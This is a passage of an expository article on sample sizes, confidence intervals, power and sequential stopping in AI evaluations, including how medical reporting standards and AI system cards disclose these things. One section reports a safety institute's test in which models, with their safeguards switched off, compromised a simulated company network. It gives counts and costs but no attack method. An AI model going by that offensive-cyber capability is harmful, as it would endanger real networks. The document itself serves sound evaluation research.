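The interval for the gap between the models will extend about 17 points either way, since 1.96 × √(0.30/40) is 0.17. If the scores come out equal, the company can rule out only a difference of more than 17 points. With that much uncertainty, the company would be able to spot a model that is hopeless at its kind of work, but could not establish a five-point advantage.

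Significance is even harder to reach than the interval suggests. With 12 disagreements, an exact McNemar test is significant at the 0.05 level only if one model wins at least ten of them. A ten-to-two split is a gap of eight tasks, or 20 points. If the company doesn't expect a gap that large, it should follow Lakens's advice and say in advance that it will not use the P value to interpret the result.

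Lakens recommends reporting the effects a study can detect at several levels of power. Here they are about 24 points at 80% power, 26 at 90% and 28 at 95%. The table also gives the power for smaller gaps, along with the chance that the company picks the better model if it simply takes the one with the higher score and tosses a coin if they tie.

| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Chance of picking the better model |
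|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5% | 72% |
| 10 points | 13% | 88% |
| 15 points | 31% | 96% |
| 20 points | 57% | 99% |
| 25 points | 84% | over 99.9% |

The company will pick one of the models anyway. If the true gap is 10 points, running the 40 tasks raises its chance of picking the better one from 50% to 88%, even though the result will probably not be statistically significant. So it has good reason to run the tasks and choose the higher scorer, but it will rarely have grounds to publish a claim that this model is better.

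Pooling could eventually support such a claim. Detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power takes about 236 tasks, or six sets of 40. Lakens counts future pooling in a small study's favour only if the researchers share their data and someone is reasonably likely to combine them. Lakens gives the example of a teacher who repeats a study with a new class every year for 12 years. AI developers replace their models much faster than that, so five other teams would have to test the same two models within months. Each team would also need its own tasks, because repeating the original 40 adds attempts but no new tasks.

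### When a small sample is worth its cost

The value of information is the amount by which data are expected to improve a decision. Suppose picking the worse model would cost the company $50,000, the true gap is 10 points, and the company has no idea beforehand which model is ahead. Choosing by coin toss then has an expected loss of $25,000. With 40 tasks the expected loss is about $6,000, so the data are worth about $19,000. A second set of 40 tasks would lower the loss to about $2,400, so it would be worth only about $3,600. A third would be worth about $1,400. If each set costs $5,000, the company should buy only the first.

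Few evaluators could estimate those numbers confidently, and Lakens grants that the calculation is notoriously difficult. The value of each extra task doesn't always decline steadily as the sample grows, either. If the company's policy is to keep its current model unless a rival is significantly better, the first few tasks are worth almost nothing. Even if the models disagree on five tasks and one model wins them all, the P value is 0.06, still above 0.05. With only ten tasks, the chance that the models disagree on at least six is below 5%, so the test could hardly ever change the decision.

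Data have no value for a decision that they cannot change, and data that people misread can make a decision worse. Lakens's argument that any data help applies to a decision process that is *well calibrated*, meaning that it doesn't give evidence more weight than it deserves. Suppose a safety team thinks a model is equally likely to misbehave in 5% of runs or never. The team runs the model ten times and sees no misbehavior. A model with the 5% rate would produce that result 60% of the time, so the probability that the model has that rate falls only from 50% to 37%. If the team had planned to monitor the model after release, but drops the monitoring because the test found nothing, it would have done better not to test at all.

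### New items or more attempts

Even with a fixed budget, an evaluator who can commission new items still has to decide how to divide the money between items and repeated attempts. Let c_item be the cost of creating one item and c_attempt the cost of one attempt. Giving a model K attempts at each of n items costs n(c_item + K·c_attempt), so a budget B pays for B/(c_item + K·c_attempt) items. Putting that number into the variance of the mean score, which has one part from the choice of items and one from luck, gives:

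Variance = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)(c_item + K·c_attempt)/B

Multiplied out, the numerator has two terms that do not depend on K, one that grows with it, K·Var(x)·c_attempt, and one that shrinks, E[σ²]·c_item/K. Their sum is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which happens at:

K* = √(E[σ²]·c_item/(Var(x)·c_attempt))

The budget B does not appear in this formula, so an evaluator who gets more money should spend it on more items and keep the number of attempts per item the same.

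In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, the variance from luck is twice the variance from difficulty. If an item costs 50 times as much as an attempt, K* is √(2 × 50), or 10. The table shows what $30,000 buys when an item costs $500 and an attempt costs $10.

| Attempts per item | Items | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 12.9 points |
| 4 | 55 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 50 | 8.8 points |
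| 20 | 42 | 9.2 points |
| 40 | 33 | 10.1 points |

Between 4 and 20 attempts per item give nearly the same precision, so a rough guess at the variances and costs is good enough. The serious mistake is to pay for 58 items and try each only once. Miller leaves out cost and advises raising K until luck contributes much less variance than difficulty. At ten attempts, luck contributes a fifth as much.

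K* is lower when the model is more consistent. For the median model in the LeetCode tests by Zhou and colleagues, luck contributed about a third as much variance as difficulty, which would make K* about 4 at the same prices. If the items already exist and cost nothing, K* is zero, which in practice means one attempt each at as many items as the budget allows. If no new items are available at any price, the evaluator spends the whole budget on attempts.

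### Twelve runs against one network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an evaluation with a single item. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest that the institute has built, and a run counts as a success if the model compromises it without human help. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts, times and costs:

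| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Wilson 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 74% |

The cost of running the model can't have been the main constraint, since 12 runs at $168 each cost about $2,000. Designing, building and securing the network took five months. Even if that work had cost only $100,000, an invented and probably low figure, K* would be about 35 runs per network with evenly spread difficulty, so 12 runs is not excessive.

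Even if every run succeeds, the true success rate could be well below 100%. The Wilson lower limit is 57% after five successes in five runs, 72% after ten in ten, and 76% after 12 in 12. Another 12 runs would be cheap and, if all succeeded, would raise the limit to 86%, but few decisions depend on whether a model breaks into a network like this at least 76% or at least 86% of the time.

With so few runs, how evaluators treat a single run can matter more than that. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Excluding that run is fair if the fault had nothing to do with how it was going. But slow runs are more likely to hit a fault than fast ones because they last longer, so excluding interrupted runs can slightly favour the model. If the interrupted run counts as a failure, the lower limit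 falls from 74% to 65%. Evaluators can easily report both figures.

The safety conclusion does not depend on either figure. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. One of its criteria is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. One genuine success shows that it can, and a dozen show that the first was not a fluke. Showing that a model lacks the ability is much harder. Ten failures in ten runs would still be compatible with a success rate of 28%, and the institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

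A few runs are also enough to compare two models when the difference is extreme. If one model succeeds in all five runs and another in none of its five, Fisher's exact test gives a P value of 0.008. Smaller differences need more runs, even when they look large. Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version solved it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The success rate doubled, but the P value is 0.37 and the 95% interval for the change runs from −12 to +60 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power takes about 42 runs of each version.

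All the runs in the table above are attempts at the same network, so the sample size for a claim about company networks in general is one. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and had no security staff watching it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Additional runs would have repeated this error. For its next version, the institute plans to test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold. Separate tests will show more about where the models' ability lies than further runs of the current version could.

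### Collecting data in stages

An evaluator who doesn't know how many tasks will be enough can spend the budget in stages, checking the results after each one to decide whether to continue. The effect on the statistics depends on the stopping rule.

Stopping as soon as a result is significant makes a false positive more likely. If two models are equally good and the evaluator tests for a difference five times as the data accumulate, there is about a 14% chance that at least one test will give a P value below 0.05. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with explaining this problem to doctors and giving them a simple table of stricter thresholds. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies methods of this kind to AI benchmarks and points out that unplanned looks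 at the data invalidate ordinary confidence intervals as well as P values.

The correction divides the 5% risk among the planned looks. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, compares several ways of doing so. With five looks, Pocock's method requires a P value below 0.0158 each time. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires one below 0.000005 at the first look, which almost no result will meet, but relaxes the threshold to 0.0417 by the last. Pocock's method therefore makes it easier to stop early, while O'Brien–Fleming keeps the threshold closer to 0.05 if the study runs to the end.

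If two models disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a 5-point gain with 90% power requires 841 tasks in a single stage. By the chapter's figures, a Pocock design with three looks would test after 323, 645 and 968 tasks. If the new model really is 5 points better, the evaluator can stop at the first look 39% of the time and needs 606 tasks on average. If there is no gain, the average is 958, more than the single-stage plan needs. The saving therefore depends on the gain being real, and the budget must cover all 968 tasks in case it isn't. Arviv and colleagues also list a rule for stopping early when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, which would reduce the cost of testing a model that is no better.

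Early stopping also exaggerates the effect. The evaluator can stop after 323 tasks only if the observed gap is at least 5.7 points, so every comparison that stops there overestimates the true gain of 5 points, even though the false-positive rate is controlled.

Stopping at a target width avoids most of that exaggeration, because the rule takes no account of which model is ahead. Arviv and colleagues applied it to a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text. Accepting a half-width of 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of running every model on everything. (A saving like this mostly reflects how much larger the benchmark was than that purpose required.)

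Width rules can still go wrong if the width depends on the score. Suppose an evaluator first checks the standard interval after 20 tasks and stops once it is within 5 percentage points either way. A model with a true solve rate of 90% will solve all 20 about 12% of the time, and the test will then end because the standard interval has zero width after a perfect score. The Wilson interval would keep the test going, but it too is designed for a sample size fixed in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead use a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of intervals, one after each task, built so that all of them contain the true value at once with, say, 95% probability. This guarantee holds even if the evaluator stops early, at any point and for any reason. For the same number of tasks, the interval is wider than a fixed-sample one.

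A small part of the full evaluation can be enough when the question is easy to settle for most models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies the idea to leaderboards and settles which of 395 models belong in the top three on MMLU using 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of the models are far from third place, so the evaluator can drop them early. Settling the same question for only the 20 highest-scoring models takes 31%.

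The AI Security Institute's tool optstop ends an evaluation once the interval is narrow enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested it on evaluations with about 200 items and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Pilditch warns that the savings are smaller for evaluations with fewer attempts per item. The tool guarantees only that the interval is narrow. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

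If the interval never reaches the target, optstop can also stop once further attempts no longer narrow it. The institute describes this as the point where the data provide no more information, but that is true only of the items already in the test. With 200 items of evenly spread difficulty, the half-width for tasks of that kind will stay at 4 points or more however many attempts are run, so an evaluator who wanted 2.5 has to find more items or report the wider interval.

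## What reporting standards ask for and what developers disclose

Readers can judge a sample size only if the evaluator publishes the reasoning behind it. Medical researchers have had formal rules about this for decades. The CONSORT guideline covers reports of finished randomised trials, and SPIRIT covers the protocols researchers write beforehand.

### What medicine asks for

The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* and the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* both ask for "How sample size was determined, including all assumptions supporting the sample size calculation". That wording alone would allow an answer based on interval width, or even on the budget, but CONSORT's accompanying explanation is narrower. It lists the main outcome, the result expected in each group, the statistical test, the false-positive rate, the power and the resulting number of participants. All four of its examples are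 power calculations, and it offers neither interval width nor budget as an alternative.

Readers should be able to repeat the sample size calculation. In one example, researchers planned an exercise trial to detect a difference of 2.1 units on an activity monitor, which corresponds to 10 to 15 minutes of brisk walking a day. With a standard deviation of 5.3 and 80% power, they needed 202 participants, or 101 per group. The usual formula gives 100 per group. They raised the total to 338 to allow for dropouts and people who didn't comply. Few AI evaluators could explain a benchmark difference in such concrete terms.

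Another example contains an arithmetic error. The researchers expected 55% of patients to improve with standard care and "a 19% increase" to 75% with the new treatment, but a 19-point increase would give 74%. After allowing for dropouts, the trial needed about 126 patients per group to detect a 20-point gain, or about 141 to detect a 19-point gain. It planned for 150, which is enough for either. Readers can check this only because the assumptions were published.

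Other medical guidance is more flexible. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* allows researchers to knowingly run an underpowered trial if they have already planned to pool it with others. It also asks researchers who run a pilot without a formal calculation to report how they chose the sample size. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, which covers social and psychological trials, goes further and accepts practical constraints such as limited time or funding. It says that authors who made no calculation in advance should give "the genuine reason" and should not produce a calculation afterwards.

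Sample size guidance also addresses interval width. *Five questions that need answering when considering the design of clinical trials* describes guidance from Britain's Health Research Authority that covers sample sizes based on confidence intervals. The checklist in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* includes items on whether the researchers sized the study to detect an effect or to estimate one, and on the unit at which they treat observations as independent. AI evaluators get this last detail wrong most often.

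Researchers don't always follow reporting standards. Two reviews of trial protocols from 2016, cited in the SPIRIT explanation, found that 99% stated a sample size, but only 57% in one review and 78% in the other gave the outcome values that the researchers had assumed. The assumptions also tend to be optimistic, with target differences set too high and standard deviations too low. Similarly, far fewer people succeeded in the Active Site trial than its researchers had assumed.

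### What guidance for AI evaluations asks for

Developers usually publish their safety tests in a model report, also called a system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard with 28 criteria for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. One criterion requires developers to state the number of test items and, if they used only part of a longer test, to give the full number and explain how they chose the subset. Another covers the uncertainty of the score and the number of runs.

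McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the number of items because it helps readers judge whether the test has enough statistical power. They don't ask developers to explain why they chose that number. Their model answer describes a test of 48 multi-part questions, all of which the developer used. If each question were pass or fail, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval at a score of 50% would be 14 points. A reader could calculate this but couldn't tell whether it was precise enough for the developer's purpose.

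A separate criterion comes closer to requiring a reason. The developer should state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the criterion's example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, with no allowance for sampling error. If the test had 48 pass-or-fail questions, a model whose true rate was exactly 60% would score below 60% almost half the time. To keep that risk under 5%, the developer would have to require 22 or fewer correct answers (46%). A report could fully meet the standard without mentioning this risk. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their standard covers how well developers report an evaluation, and that a badly flawed evaluation can still comply.

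*Evaluation Cards* makes the broadest request. Its draft checklist asks for a "power analysis or other sample size justification", the effects the evaluation can detect, and a defence of the false-positive rate. The word "other" leaves room for justifications based on interval width or a limited budget. The checklist is based on a review of 52 documents, including two chapters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Experts are now discussing the draft in a formal consultation.

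The same project runs a public platform that collects results for 5,816 models. Its reporting fields cover less than the checklist does. They include the size of each benchmark and, optionally, the standard error and confidence interval, but not the reason for the size, so the platform won't prompt anyone to start giving reasons. Its designers left out items that rarely appear in published reports, because evaluators have seldom filled in forms that require them. That is probably wise, since 96.5% of the results they collected already lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

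Kaur proposes a much more demanding template for red-team tests that find no harmful output. Its 22 fields include the unit, the correlation within clusters, the effective sample size, an upper confidence limit, the minimum detectable effect and the claim the result supports. Kaur maintains that laboratories already have all the necessary data. That seems too optimistic for at least one field, the rate at which the test procedure would draw harmful output from an acceptably safe model. Kaur concedes elsewhere that this rate is hard to estimate.

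| Guidance | Number of items | Measure of uncertainty | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Evaluation Cards*, draft checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Evaluation Cards*, platform | Yes | Optional | No |
| Kaur, template | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the minimum detectable effect |

NIST's guidance on statistical models mainly concerns the interval, particularly whether it describes the fixed set of questions or the wider population. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators should ideally calculate power before making a comparison. They add that the supply of cases, time and money often limits the number of cases, especially when doctors have to review the output. They also note that researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as acceptable performance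 on many measures. An evaluator can calculate power without an agreed standard, but will struggle to justify the effect size used in the calculation.

### What developers publish

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one harm rate in these documents came with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. Without both numbers, a reader can't calculate even the simplest interval. None of the documents described how strongly results within a cluster were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents are no longer recent.

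Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too. If a prompt counted as harmful when any of its five responses was, that rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The card mentions that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, but doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, which would have been enough to calculate the rate.

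More recent documents give more counts but often omit intervals, as Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro does for its cybersecurity results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is far more detailed than the Claude 2 card. For its test on 45 software problems, it discloses much of what McCaslin and colleagues ask for, but it omits an interval and gives two conflicting figures for the number of trials.

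In the final count of the card's staff survey, 0 of 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Even if we take their answers at face value and treat the 16 as a random sample, the Wilson interval for the share of similar staff who hold this view extends to 19%. A reader who sees only "0 of 16" might think staff across the company were nearly unanimous.

Some academic evaluators disclose much more. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses pairs of prompts and publishes its detectable effects in advance. Its test of unequal refusals originally had 30 pairs. If the model treated the two prompts differently in nine pairs, about 91% of those differences would have to go the same way for the test to have 80% power. The researchers added 20 pairs because of this power analysis. They report that even with 50 pairs, detecting a three-to-one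 imbalance would require differing results in about 30, or 60% of the total.

*Qistas* also has rules for samples that are too small to test. Subjects with 30 to 40 pairs get an interval but no significance test, and the software labels anything below 25 pairs "insufficient sample". Because the label is automatic, nobody can drop it when a small sample produces a striking result.

*Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents leak private information, has a similar table of detectable differences. With a sample of 117, the main study could detect a difference of 11.7 points in leakage rates with 80% power, or 14.8 points with 95%. These figures depend on leakage being fairly rare. If the rates were near 50%, two groups of 117 could detect only a difference of about 18 points with 80% power. A second table gives the power for the differences the study observed, which is above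 99.7% in every case. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says such post-hoc power has no value, so readers can ignore the second table and use the first.

### Three specimen justifications

A good justification can be short. The three below are for imaginary evaluations and use the formulas for interval width, thresholds and power. An evaluator who wants to estimate a capability could write:

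> We use 200 independently written tasks, and the model attempts each one four times. In a pilot, the tasks' average scores had a variance of 0.125, so the 95% interval for tasks of this kind should extend about 5 percentage points either side of the score, which was our target. The sample cannot reliably distinguish a solve rate of 60% from one of 65%.

The first sentence gives the sample size in tasks, so readers are unlikely to mistake the 800 attempts for it. If the budget had determined the number of tasks, the evaluator should say so in that sentence, as *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration* recommends, and present the 5 points as a consequence rather than a target.

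For a test against a capability threshold of 50%, the starting assumption belongs in the statement as well:

> We use 211 independent tasks with one attempt each, and we treat the model as dangerous unless the upper end of its 90% interval is below 50%. With a variance of 0.25 at a solve rate of 50% and 0.24 at 40%, we would wrongly clear a model at 50% at most 5% of the time and clear a model at 40% about 90% of the time. A model at 45% will fail more often than it passes, so a failure does not show that the model has reached 50%.

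A company that is comparing a new model with its current one could write:

> The sample size is 628 tasks, and both models attempt each task once. We expect their results to differ on 20% of tasks, so the variance of the difference is about 0.20. The comparison has 80% power to detect a gain of 5 points, the smallest that would make us switch. It would detect a 2-point gain only about one time in five, so a non-significant result will not show that the models are equally good.

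Each of these describes a plan, which the evaluator should publish alongside what happened. CONSORT guidelines call for researchers to explain any difference between the planned and final sample size, but an AI evaluator will often run exactly the planned number of tasks and find a different variance than expected. Suppose the two models in the last example differ on 30% of tasks instead of 20%. The interval for the gain then extends 4.3 points on either side instead of 3.5, and the power to detect a 5-point gain was about 63%.
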